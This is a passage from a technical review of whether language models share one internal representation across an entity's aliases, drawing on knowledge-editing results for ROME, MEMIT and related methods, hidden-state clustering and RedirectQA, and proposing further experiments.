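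In Llama 2 7B, the score for varied names rose from 0.3 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell by layer 16. Across the models, the clusters were clearest about a fifth of the way through the network. This timing supports the view that different names lead to one shared representation. If GPT-2 XL follows the same pattern, the representations of an entity's names become most similar at around layer 10, well before layer 18, where ROME makes its edits. The early rise also makes it less likely that two names have similar states only because the model has already added the same facts to each.

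The results are weakest, though, for very different names, which would make the best alias tests. All five models did noticeably worse when the difference between an entity's names exceeded 0.8. For example, the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia also went by "Taugrés", which shares almost no letters with the first name. Llama 2 7B had an F1 score of 0.5 in cases like this.

Other features of the method could make the states look more alike than they would in an alias test. Because the model had already processed the whole sentence once, its states could reflect surrounding words that help identify the entity. A prompt such as "Samuel Clemens was born in" provides much less context. Linear discriminant analysis, which Sakata and colleagues used to find the 20 dimensions, also uses the entity labels to pick out directions that separate the entities. They applied the same analysis to FastText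 vectors, which represent words without context, and those scored lower, so the labels alone can't explain the result. But an entity's names may agree in some directions even if their full states differ in many other ways.

Sakata and colleagues also compared the unedited Llama 2 7B's answers when organisations were given different names. They used prompts such as "[X] was founded in" for 20 organisations with similar-looking names and 20 with very different ones. On average, 71% of an organisation's names led to its most common answer in the first group, and only 39% in the second. Some of the unusual names may be rare, but if the model had mapped all of an organisation's names to one state, it should have given the same answer each time, so the idea of a shared representation looks false, at least for these organisations.

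### Reading an entity out of a hidden state

*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a more direct way to find out what a hidden state represents, which is to have the model describe it. A researcher takes the hidden state of one token, substitutes it for the hidden state of a token such as "x" in a new prompt, and lets the model continue. If the new prompt asks for a description of "x", the continuation may describe the entity that the state came from.

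With this technique, the model's description of a multi-token name becomes more specific over the early layers, which fits the idea that these layers gradually identify the entity the text refers to. The description also depends on the layer where the state is inserted. When researchers inserted the state for "Paris Hilton" at layer 7 or later of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, the model instead described "x" as a placeholder or variable, by which point it had already begun to process "x" itself.

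Descriptions give a more demanding test than names, because they may not contain any of the words in the entity's name. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) applies the same technique to questions that describe an intermediate entity without naming it. The researchers could sometimes read out the entity's name at the end of the description, and when they could, the name nearly always appeared first in the early layers. If a description can lead to a state from which the model produces the entity's name, an alias could plausibly do so too. However, read-outs from early layers can be noisy enough to include the right entity by accident, so *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) filters them.

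Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tried to recover an entity's exact name from the model's hidden state at the name's last token. They trained one additional input vector per layer to make the model write out the name from that state. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly without seeing the original text, compared with 9% for random sequences of three tokens. The middle layers worked best, and a name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its length.

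So a single state often contains enough information to reconstruct a whole name, and this is much less true of arbitrary text. Whether this supports the shared view depends on which name the model writes. If "NYC" and "New York City" lead to the same state, the model should write the same name for both, probably the more common one. If it writes "NYC" for one and "New York City" for the other, the states still record which name was in the text. Morand and colleagues counted "New York City" as a failure when the state came from "NYC", but their overall score can't distinguish these possibilities. A model with fully shared states could still score well, because ordinary text mostly uses the common names.

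### Similar states and interchangeable states

Even a perfect cluster wouldn't prove that two names share the representation that matters for editing. The states for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" could agree in 20 dimensions that the later layers never use, but differ in the dimensions the model uses to retrieve facts. To test whether the shared dimensions affect the model's answers, researchers would have to change the states and see how the answers change.

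Sakata and colleagues inserted the state for a name, such as "San Diego", into a prompt that asked whether "X" referred to San Diego or San Francisco. With states from the early layers, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was more accurate for entities with clearer clusters, but the correlation was weak, at 0.18.

This shows that the model can use some of the information in the state. But Morand and colleagues found that a state often contains the name itself, so the model could have picked the right option by matching the words "San Diego", without identifying the city. A closer precedent is a translation study by Dumas and colleagues (2025), described in *Before the Word* (2026). They moved internal states between translation prompts and argued from the results that a model can represent a concept separately from the language it will express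 it in. Words for one concept in two languages are rather like two names for one person, although an ordinary concept doesn't have facts such as a birthplace or a sibling that could be edited.

Copying a model's internal state from one alias to another would test the shared view more directly. In an unedited model, copying the state at the end of "Mark Twain" to the end of "Samuel Clemens" would reveal little, because the answer is "Missouri" under either name. Names that produce different answers would be more useful. Suppose that a model dates the founding of Saski Baskonia to 1959 but gives 1970 when the prompt calls the team "Taugrés". A researcher could copy the first state into the second prompt at each layer in turn. If the answer changes to 1959 after the swap at layer 8, the two states were not interchangeable there, however close together they were. If it remains 1970, the difference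 must come from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier tokens of the name, which the swap leaves in place.

Researchers could test why an edit carried over to an alias by swapping only part of the state. Suppose that an edit under "Mark Twain" also makes the model answer "Dublin" for Samuel Clemens. Just before the edited layer, they replace only the 20 dimensions that identify Clemens with the corresponding part of the state for Jane Austen. In a second run, they keep those 20 dimensions and replace the rest. The shared view predicts that "Dublin" will disappear in the first run and survive in the second, because the edit depends on what identifies the man and not on the remaining traces of his name. If the opposite happens, the edit must have reached the alias by some other route, such as similar wording.

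Mixing two states could also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to identity. The experiment would therefore need a control that replaces 20 randomly chosen dimensions, after which the model should normally still answer "Dublin".

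## The case that edited facts are tied to particular names

Editing methods work on strings. When ROME changes Mark Twain's birthplace to Dublin in a model, it searches for a value that makes the model write "Dublin" after prompts containing "Mark Twain", and it never uses the name "Samuel Clemens". On the name-bound view, the edit only changes which words the model writes after certain other words, and leaves whatever the model had learned about the man as it was.

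Even if edited facts are tied to particular names, the model's original knowledge of Twain may not be. A stronger claim is that the model stores its original knowledge by name too, so it never had a single set of facts about the man for an edit to change. Most of the evidence concerns edits, so the stronger claim requires further argument.

### Replacing the name in the question

Yao and colleagues call their alias test Subject Replace. They replaced the edited subject in the question with an alias from Wikidata, or with a synonym written by GPT-4 if the subject was not in Wikidata. For example, the gene PRDM16 became "PR domain containing 16", and table tennis became "ping pang". The zsRE part of the test has 293 questions.

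The table compares the alias scores with the same methods' ordinary zsRE scores, in per cent:

| Model and editor | Editing prompt | Paraphrase | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 17.79 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 27.73 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 37.42 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 42.45 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 54.70 | 49.20 | 72.96 |
| GPT-J, in-context editing | 99.96 | 99.87 | 88.77 |
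| GPT-J, T-Patcher | 97.12 | 94.95 | 96.65 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT | 77.30 | 71.44 | 30.98 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME | 99.34 | 95.49 | 44.57 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, in-context editing | 100.00 | 99.95 | 85.54 |

After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the new object for about 95% of reworded questions that kept the edited name, but for only 37% of questions that used an alias. Yao and colleagues conclude that SERAC, MEND, ROME and MEMIT "can only adapt to a specific subject entity expression" and don't generalize to the concept behind it. Cohen and colleagues found the opposite in RippleEdits, where ROME's alias scores on GPT-J were all above 90%.

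Some of the alias questions also change the wording around the name. One edit concerns when the Liu Song dynasty "was abolished", while its alias question asks about "the end of the Former Song dynasty". But ROME performs well on reworded questions when the name stays the same, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 60 points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because with 293 questions it would normally move the score by at most about six points.

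Of the four low scores, SERAC's is the weakest evidence for the name-bound view, because SERAC leaves GPT-J's weights alone. If its classifier doesn't connect "ping pang" with an edit about table tennis, we learn nothing from the failure about how GPT-J represents the sport. Yao and colleagues attribute SERAC's low score to the classifier and the small second model that produces its edited answers. The case therefore rests mainly on MEND, ROME and MEMIT, which change GPT-J's weights.

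Fine-tuning succeeded on only 54.70% of zsRE's editing prompts, yet it scored 72.96% under aliases. An edit that fails under the edited name should rarely succeed under another one, so the alias questions probably cover an easier set of edits. If so, ROME's drop is more striking, because ROME failed on most aliases even though the edits were easier.

However, fine-tuning's alias score doesn't show that the edit reached a concept shared by the subject's names. Yao and colleagues also tested the model on other attributes of the edited subject, which should have stayed the same. GPT-J kept only 12.88% of its earlier answers after fine-tuning, compared with 78.94% after ROME. A model that gives the new object in answer to almost any question about a subject may also give it under an alias without having connected the two names.

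The results of in-context editing are harder to reconcile with the bolder claim. GPT-J gave the new object for 88.77% of the aliases when the prompt stated the edit under the original name. It may have copied some of these answers without recognising the alias, but the result is consistent with GPT-J being able to connect the names in some way that edits to its weights don't use. Scores on one model ranged from 18% to 97%, which also suggests that the results depend heavily on the editing method.

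### Edits that miss synonyms

Yao and colleagues cite an earlier investigation by Jacques Thibodeau (2022), who argued that ROME mostly edits associations between tokens rather than the concepts the tokens stand for. He edited GPT-2's fact about what cheese is made from, but the edit had no effect when he asked about "fromage", the French word for cheese. Edits of this kind did sometimes change the model's predictions for cheddar, feta and other individual cheeses. He suggested that ROME affects whatever is close to the edited word in the model's internal space.

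Thibodeau's results complicate the idea that an edit is tied to one string. His edit to "cheese" didn't carry over to "fromage", which means the same thing, but it did affect words with other meanings, such as "cheddar". The update formula would predict this if the key for "cheese" were closer to the key for "cheddar" than to the key for "fromage". GPT-2 may also have learned the French word poorly, since its training text was mostly English. The tests were informal and covered only a few words, and he found that the results varied with the prompt.

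Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, reached a similar conclusion after a broader set of experiments. They dispute Meng and colleagues' proposal that MLP weights work as a memory from which the model recalls facts. They argue that these weights store "token expression patterns", which often look like knowledge but fail when the wording changes.

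In one example, ROME changed GPT-2 XL's completion of "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer". The edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia", the medical term. Before the edit, it had recommended a dentist for all three terms, so the failure can't be due to a missing association between odontalgia and dentists. The model may have learned the answer separately for each term, or it may have a single representation of toothache that the edit didn't change. A toothache isn't a named entity, but the test is similar to an alias test because it rewords the subject of the edited association.

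ROME can also change a model's grammar, which involves no facts about entities. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The model then made the same mistake after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit had made "is" more likely when the subject was "the authors", without changing any general rule about plural subjects. If ROME can do this for a grammatical error, a successful edit under "Mark Twain" is weak evidence that it changed a fact about the man. It might only have made "Dublin" more likely when that name appears.

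This argument shows that ROME can edit things other than facts. The weights could still hold facts, since one matrix could store both facts and patterns of grammar, and ROME could change either.

Niu and colleagues found a similar reliance on patterns of wording without using ROME. In BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, they found a single neuron that was important for predicting "these" and "those". Switching it off made plural words less likely. It also affected "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but occurs more often with plural ones. The neuron seems to respond to which words occur together as well as to grammar. Facts about people could depend on similar patterns, in which case the model would link "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" each to the words that usually accompany that name.

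### When the object changes its wording

Niu and colleagues also ran a larger synonym test, with 568 items, but it rewords the object of the fact and keeps the subject's name. For example, they would edit the philosopher Anaxagoras's field of work from philosophy to linguistics, then check whether the model assigned a higher probability to "linguist" than to "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a". ROME succeeded on the editing prompt in 99.82% of cases with GPT-2 XL and 100% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When the answer was an occupation, the scores fell to 52.35% and 58.36%.

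Even these scores may overstate how well the edits worked, because an unedited model sometimes assigns a higher probability to the wrong occupation than to the right one, as GPT-2 XL did with some of CounterFact's false objects.

The test bears only indirectly on aliases. Every question contains the name used in the edit, so even a model with one shared representation for all of Anaxagoras's names could fail it. The result also provides a possible explanation for failures under aliases that has nothing to do with names. If ROME's new value mostly raises the probability of the word "linguistics", and does little to represent linguistics as Anaxagoras's profession, the edit may fail after any sizeable change to the question.

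The choice of prompt is also a problem. When ROME searches for a new value, it penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a". Niu and colleagues use the same prompt to check whether the occupation has changed. ROME was partly designed to prevent the change they were looking for, so the low scores may reflect this penalty as much as any general inability to handle synonyms. The toothache example doesn't have this problem.

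Reversed questions produced even lower scores. After an edit made Ottawa the capital of Italy, Niu and colleagues asked the model for the capital of Italy and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to Ottawa than to Rome. On two sets of questions about capitals, GPT-2 XL scored about 24% and 25%, and Llama 2 scored about 33% and 34%. These results fit the idea that an edit attaches new words to a particular string. However, the test requires a new answer about Italy, a different entity from the one edited, so a model that shared all its facts between Ottawa's names might still fail.

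### Several facts under one name

If edits attach to the vector for a name, several edits to the same name should interfere with each other. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports such an effect for MEMIT. The experiment used two sets of false facts that were identical except that each fact in one set had a different subject, while all the facts in the other shared one subject. The number of edits made almost no difference to the success rate when the subjects were different, but when the subject was the same, performance dropped sharply with only two edits, and fewer than half succeeded when there were ten.

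The reason lies in how MEMIT uses keys. Suppose that it has to write two facts about Mark Twain, a new birthplace with the value v₁ and a new profession with the value v₂. Both have nearly the same key, k, because both keys come from the last token of his name. Leaving aside the part of MEMIT's objective that protects old facts, it minimises

‖W′k − v₁‖² + ‖W′k − v₂‖².

The matrix can return only one vector for k, and the error is smallest when that vector is the average, (v₁ + v₂)/2. With ten facts, each new value makes up only a tenth of the average, and the rest comes from values meant for other facts.

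This shows that MEMIT edits a vector associated with the subject and has no separate place to write each fact. But all the edits in the second set used the same name, so the interference would occur whether the vector belongs to that name or represents the entity and is the same for all its names.

A small change to the experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could make ten edits about Mark Twain, five under that name and five under "Samuel Clemens". If both names produce the same key, the edits should interfere as badly as ten edits under one name. If the keys are very different, only five edits share each key, and more of them should succeed. Researchers would test each fact under the name used to edit it, so the result wouldn't depend on whether any edit transfers to an alias. But the result would only describe the layers that MEMIT changes, and the two names could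 still lead to the same state later in the network.

### Alias scores since 2023

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, report separate alias scores for six editing methods on 120 edits from RippleEdits' POPULAR set. The results, in per cent, are:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, edited fact | GPT-2 XL, alias | Llama 2 7B, edited fact | Llama 2 7B, alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 25 | 48 | 24 |
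| ROME | 96 | 53 | 99 | 73 |
| MEMIT | 55 | 22 | 98 | 79 |
| In-context editing | 96 | 1 | 93 | 5 |
| SAKE | 45 | 70 | 47 | 63 |
| MEGA | 80 | 64 | 82 | 64 |

SAKE and the paper's own method, MEGA, alter the model's internal states as it answers, without changing its weights. SAKE does this at the last layer, and MEGA does it over a range of middle and late layers.

Low alias scores reappeared in a later experiment with GPT-2 XL, which supports the name-bound view. ROME nearly always changed the edited fact, but the model gave the new answer to only about half of the alias questions. The gap was smaller in Llama 2, a newer model that did much better with both ROME and MEMIT. Each method succeeded on roughly three-quarters of its alias questions. Yao and colleagues found a smaller improvement from GPT-J to GPT-NeoX, which has more than three times as many parameters.

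The scores for in-context editing are so low that they probably reflect the prompt. Yao and colleagues tested the same technique, IKE, and got 88.77% on GPT-J. IKE's prompt includes worked examples, some of which show that the model should keep its old answer when a question falls outside the edit. A model that mistakes an alias for a different subject might follow those examples and give the old answer. That would be a failure to connect the names while reading the prompt, and wouldn't show how the model stores its facts. The SAKE results also need careful interpretation because SAKE scored higher on aliases than on the edited facts themselves. The two kinds of question evidently differ in difficulty or in how easily SAKE affects them.

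These results are recent, but they come from older models; Llama 2 dates from 2023. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *UniEdit*, a much larger benchmark that includes aliases, and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B as well as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It has 311,000 entries from 25 subject areas, and a single question can combine an alias with several steps of reasoning or a reversed relation. Such questions are closer to real use, but when a model gets one wrong, we can't tell whether the alias was the problem. It is still an open question whether edits to today's frontier models would miss aliases as often.

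### From name-bound edits to name-bound knowledge

There is fairly strong evidence that many edits depend on a particular name, at least for ROME and MEMIT in older models. The bolder claim that the model's original knowledge also depends on the name requires the further assumption that the edit changed what the model had used to produce the old answer.

This premise is doubtful because ROME doesn't erase the old value. A model could store Twain's birthplace once, somewhere that both names lead to, and still answer "Missouri" for Samuel Clemens after the edit. The edit would then be tied to only one name, even though both names shared the original fact.

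A failed edit may still be some evidence for separate representations. Suppose, for illustration, that ROME would miss 95% of aliases if an entity's names had separate representations, and would still miss 60% if the names shared their facts, because it often adds the new value in the wrong place. A miss would then favour separate representations by a factor of only 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. The factor will be small whenever the editing method is likely to fail even on names that share their facts. Multiplying the factors for all of ROME's misses in the Subject Replace test could overstate the evidence, because one weakness in the method could have caused most of them.

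Neither group quite makes the bolder claim. Yao and colleagues draw their conclusion about editing methods. Niu and colleagues go further and deny that the patterns in MLP weights amount to knowledge, but they don't extend this to the whole model. They argue that researchers should study a model's attention and layers together to find out how it produces facts. This leaves room for an entity's names to share a representation in some part of the network that ROME doesn't edit.

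The best support for the bolder claim comes from an unedited model. Sakata and colleagues found that Llama 2 often gave different answers under an organisation's different names, and no editing method can have caused that. But this evidence concerns names that already get different answers, and the model may simply not recognise some of them. Models usually give the same answers about Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens before any edit. For pairs like this, the main evidence for separate knowledge is still the failed edit, which could also occur in a model with shared knowledge.

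## The case that names are partly shared or linked

An intermediate view, between full sharing and full separation, has two versions. In the first, the model's states for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" partly overlap, so a fact the model learned under one name is partly available under the other. In the second, the model links the names by storing the fact that Clemens was Twain, but it doesn't always use that fact when it would help.

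Comparing an unedited model's answers under different names can test both versions without depending on an editing method.

### One fact under several names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, made this comparison on a large scale with a dataset called RedirectQA. Wikipedia's redirect pages forward readers from "NYT", for example, to the article on The New York Times. Many redirects are labelled by type, such as pseudonym, initialism or misspelling. Nishida and colleagues selected 33 common types that give another form of the subject's name, leaving out those such as book titles that redirect to the author. They also removed redirect names that matched an existing English label in Wikidata, since these might refer to something else.

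RedirectQA has 14,672 facts about 16 relations. Each fact has a question that uses the article's title, which Nishida and colleagues call the canonical name, and at least one that uses a redirect name. This gives 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name. The redirect is an alternative name or abbreviation in 8,667 pairs, a spelling variant in 4,928, and a common error in 2,884. Some pairs are in more than one group.

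All 13 models tested, from the 410-million-parameter Pythia to GPT-4o mini, got some facts right under one name and wrong under another. Answers were most consistent for spelling variants and least for alternative names and abbreviations, with common errors generally in between. Initialisms were especially hard. Long forms of a name caused less trouble, possibly because they often repeat words from the canonical name. Larger models were more consistent in several model families, though not always. A second wording of the questions gave much the same pattern.

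For example, Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but answered "actor" for his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the model did better with the redirect name. It wrongly answered that José García Castro plays baseball, but correctly answered that Pepillo II, the same man, plays soccer.

In a preliminary test, Nishida and colleagues added redirect names to PopQA, an older set of questions, and compared Pythia-12B's answers under the canonical and redirect names in 14,489 pairs. The model was right under both names in 4,285 pairs, only under the canonical name in 2,821, only under the redirect name in 608, and under neither in 6,775. Correctness therefore changed with the name in 23.7% of pairs, but this understates the problem, because pairs where the model was wrong both times count as consistent. Of the facts the model got right under the canonical name, it got about 40%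 wrong under the redirect name.

The same counts are evidence against complete separation. Pythia-12B was right under the redirect name 60% of the time when it was right under the canonical name, but only 8% of the time when it was wrong there. However, separate copies could produce some of this difference. Training text may often mention a famous person's birthplace under each name, and some answers are easy to guess whatever the name.

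### How often the model has read each name

If a model stores facts separately for each name, its accuracy on questions that use a name should depend on how often that name appears in its training text. More training text about "Pelé" shouldn't help it answer questions about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", his full name. Nishida and colleagues tested this on ten models with public training data, using a program that links names in text to Wikipedia entities. For each question, they counted how often the training text refers to the entity by exactly the name in the question (name frequency) and by any of its names (entity frequency).

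For redirect names in Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.196 with the logarithm of entity frequency and 0.146 with that of name frequency. But the two frequencies are themselves correlated, since every mention of a name also counts towards the entity's total. A partial correlation removes this overlap. With E for log entity frequency, N for log name frequency and A for accuracy, it is

ρ(E, A | N) = (r_EA − r_EN r_NA) / √((1 − r_EN²)(1 − r_NA²)),

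where each r is an ordinary correlation. This is the correlation that remains between E and A after subtracting what N predicts linearly about each. The results for Pythia-12B were:

| Names in the questions | Entity frequency, controlling for name frequency | Name frequency, controlling for entity frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| Canonical | 0.148 | −0.009 |

So if two redirect names are equally rare, the model tends to do better on the one that belongs to the more frequently mentioned entity. This is hard to explain if each name has an independent copy of the facts. The name's own frequency also matters a little for redirect names, which suggests that sharing is incomplete, although a model with fully shared representations might also fail to recognise some rare names. For canonical names, the value of −0.009 is not significantly different from zero. This may be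 weak evidence about the model, because most mentions of an entity probably use its canonical name. Nishida and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between name frequency and entity frequency for canonical names, which leaves little variation for name frequency to explain.

Entity frequency had a positive partial correlation in all ten models, for both kinds of name. In the OLMo 2 family, though, its partial correlation on redirect names fell from 0.125 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.065 in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the one for name frequency rose from 0.084 to 0.114. We'd expect the opposite if larger models linked an entity's names more closely, but the models also had different training budgets.

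All these effects are small: a partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The entity effect could also arise without any connection between names. Text that mentions Edson Arantes do Nascimento often mentions Pelé and the same facts nearby, so the model could learn those facts under both names at once. And "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" count as different names although they share nearly all their characters, so training on one would help with the other even if the model had no representation of Coetzee himself. It would be useful to repeat the analysis using only redirect names that share no words with the canonical name.

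Nishida and colleagues did not edit any of the models or examine their internal states. Their results suggest that a model's knowledge is partly tied to names, but we can't tell from them how much of an edit would reach an alias.

### Whether the model knows that two names match

If a model links two names by storing the fact that they refer to the same entity, it might be able to state that fact. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair they made two false ones, one by changing a random character in a name and the other by substituting a similar but different entity. The model was correct on 33.4% of the true pairs and 71.1% of the false ones. The average, 52.2%, is barely better than chance.

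This is weak support for the linked version of the view, at least for this model. The identity results also don't match the pattern in the factual questions. The model's answers were most consistent for spelling variants, but it recognised those as the same entity at about chance level. Similar tokens probably explain why "Nicolas Sarközy" works almost as well as "Nicolas Sarkozy", without the model having to store the fact that they are the same man. Pythia-12B recognised initialisms and long names about equally well, but its answers were more consistent for long names.

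The test may underestimate the model's knowledge. Pythia was not trained to follow instructions, so it may handle yes-or-no questions badly. Some of the false pairs are also doubtful. Changing one more letter in a misspelling of "Stan Coveleski" arguably produces another misspelling of the same name, so "yes" would be a reasonable answer.

Even when the training text states that two names refer to the same thing, a model may not use that information. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment with fictitious chatbots. Some training documents described what a chatbot called Pangolin does. Others said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, without mentioning its task. The researchers then tested whether a model would do Pangolin's task when the prompt referred only to "Latent's AI assistant". The best model did so 9% of the time. We can't tell how many failures occurred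 because the model never stored the connection, and how many because it stored the connection but didn't use it.

A model might also link an alias to its entity too late to use the edited fact. According to *Before the Word*, *Hopping Too Late* found that copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of wrong answers to questions with an unnamed intermediate entity. Researchers could try the same with an alias after an edit. If the edited model answers "Missouri" for Samuel Clemens but "Dublin" once they copy a later state back, it probably identified Clemens as Twain only after the layers that could have supplied the new birthplace.

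### Predicting how far an edit spreads

Degrees of sharing should also be visible in edited models, since an edit should carry over more strongly between facts that depend on more of the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure of this overlap called GradSim:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇_θ P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇_θ P(a_y | q_y)).

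Here x is the fact to edit and y is a related fact, each with a question q and its answer a, and θ is the model's weights. The gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the answer. If training moves the weights a small step η along the first gradient, the probability of the second answer changes by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. Raising the first probability therefore also raises the second when GradSim is near 1, but has almost no effect on it when GradSim is 0.

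For a single MLP matrix W, there is a simple relation between GradSim and the keys. If only the name's last token matters, the gradient for each fact is δkᵀ, where k is the key and δ shows how the answer depends on the matrix's output. The dot product of two such gradients is (δₓ·δ_y)(kₓ·k_y), so

GradSim = cos(δₓ, δ_y) × cos(kₓ, k_y).

If the keys for Twain and Clemens have a cosine of 0.5 and the δ vectors have a cosine of 0.8, GradSim is 0.4. Unlike the alias fraction, GradSim reflects whether the later layers use the matrix's output in the same way for both names. But it leaves out ROME's weighting by C⁻¹, so it can't give the exact share of a ROME edit that reaches an alias.

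Qin and colleagues compared GradSim with the results of ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mostly on the POPULAR set of RippleEdits. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, counted how many contained the right new answer, and measured how much the edit raised that answer's log-probability. The correlation with GradSim was as high as 0.85, but this covers all four kinds of question where the answer should change, not aliases alone. When they labelled the results by kind of question, GradSim worked consistently across them, including for aliases.

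Two facts can also have a high GradSim even when an edit to one should not carry over to the other. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar. In another kind of error, which Qin and colleagues call over-ripple, the edited model answered "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks, and "Syria" had a higher GradSim with the edit than "Arabic" did. The same errors could happen under an alias. If a model answers "Dublin" when asked where Samuel Clemens was born, we'd also want to check that it doesn't answer "Dublin" when asked where he died.

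Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a Chinese–English model, in one language and asked the question in the other. GradSim was close to zero, and the new answer rarely carried over. A name in Chinese characters is rather like an alias that shares no words with the edited name, but in this test the rest of the question changed language too.

Qin and colleagues warn that their correlation does not establish that similar gradients cause an edit to spread. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, later found that a simpler measure predicted changes to unedited facts better than GradSim did. The measure compares hidden states at the last token of each subject, in a single middle layer. Across three models and five editing methods, its rank correlation with the size of these changes was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. A separate layer-by-layer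 analysis gave lower values for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71. This evidence is also correlational, and it covers changes in either direction, whether or not they are correct.

Similar hidden states are also common among facts about different people. In GPT-J, the hidden state for Audrey Hepburn's place of birth had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those for 1,222 of 11,427 other facts. One cluster of similar facts covered 397 subjects, and 87.9% of the connections in it were between different subjects. So a cosine similarity of 0.7 between two names for Hepburn would not be good evidence that they partly share a representation of her, unless the similarity between her names and those of other actresses was much lower.

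### When keys are close together

In June 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* that closer keys don't always help an edit spread. They tested ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other editing methods on GPT-J. For each edit, they collected facts that should change with it and others that should stay the same. For example, if the president of the United States changes from Biden to Trump, the First Lady should change too, but the capital should not. On average, the methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should change, but also corrupted 64.7% of those that should stay the same.

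Huang and colleagues then measured the cosine between the key for each edit and the keys for the related facts at the edited layer. They divided the edits into three equal groups by average proximity. The right changes were most common in the middle group. Unwanted changes became more common as proximity increased.

Their explanation is that the related facts usually need different new values. One matrix has trouble returning very different values for nearly identical keys, because for any edited matrix W′,

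‖W′k₁ − W′k₂‖ ≤ ‖W′‖ × ‖k₁ − k₂‖.

If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values must be 5 apart, the norm of W′ has to be at least 50. A norm that large could also greatly change the output for other keys.

This problem shouldn't arise for aliases, because an edit should give Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens the same new birthplace. If Huang and colleagues' explanation is right, the success rate for aliases should keep rising as the keys get closer, without peaking in the middle. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the facts that should change were logical consequences of each edit, not the same fact under other names. They also didn't move any keys, so edits with very close keys may differ from the others in some other way that affects the results.

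### Partial sharing or a mixture of pairs

An average transfer rate can't show whether names partly share a representation. If an edit carries over to 60% of aliases, each pair of names might share enough of a representation for most edits to succeed, or 60% of the pairs might be fully merged and the other 40% completely separate. Most of the graded results so far are averages. Sakata and colleagues, for example, averaged their clustering scores over entities whose names differed to a similar extent. When the average fell for very different names, the clusters could have become looser for every entity, or a few entities could have split into separate clusters for each name.

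Some names seem to be almost completely merged. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a search for single neurons that identify an entity. In the main model, most variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron, in layer 2, and different forms of "FBI" shared another. An initialism can therefore be as well connected as a spelling variant, even though initialisms did badly on average in RedirectQA. The pattern was much less consistent in other model families, and names that share a neuron may still differ in the rest of the state.

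Qin and colleagues noticed that their results formed two distinct clusters, which they suggest correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. The clusters need not mean that some facts are connected and others are not. They could also appear if the degree of sharing varied smoothly, because a small shift can change which answer the model ranks highest. A better test would examine the distribution of the shifts themselves, before the model turns them into an answer.

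Researchers could also test many facts about the same pair of names. For example, they could make ten edits about Mark Twain, one at a time, restoring the original model after each, and ask about each new fact under "Samuel Clemens", then do the same for a hundred other pairs. If every pair had the same 60% chance of success on each edit, independently of the others, most pairs would score between four and eight out of ten, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If 60% of pairs shared a single representation and the rest had separate ones, nearly all would score ten or zero, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. Real results would be less clear-cut, since some facts are harder to edit and some aliases are harder to recognise.

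A score of six out of ten could still come from a link that the model uses only some of the time. Varying the strength of the edit might help here. In ROME, a researcher could replace the new value v* with

Wk* + s(v* − Wk*),

where s = 1 is the usual edit and s = 0.5 makes half the change. Suppose that the old birthplace leads the new one by 2 logits under both names, and that the full edit shifts the difference by 8 under "Mark Twain". If the later layers are roughly linear, the answer under that name changes once s passes 0.25. If "Samuel Clemens" leads to the same state, its answer should change at the same point. If it receives half of the edit, s has to pass 0.5, and if it receives a fifth, s has to pass 1.25, so the usual edit would fail but a slightly stronger one would work. A link that took the model all the way to the state for Twain would give a threshold near 0.25 on the questions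 where the model used it, and no change on the others.

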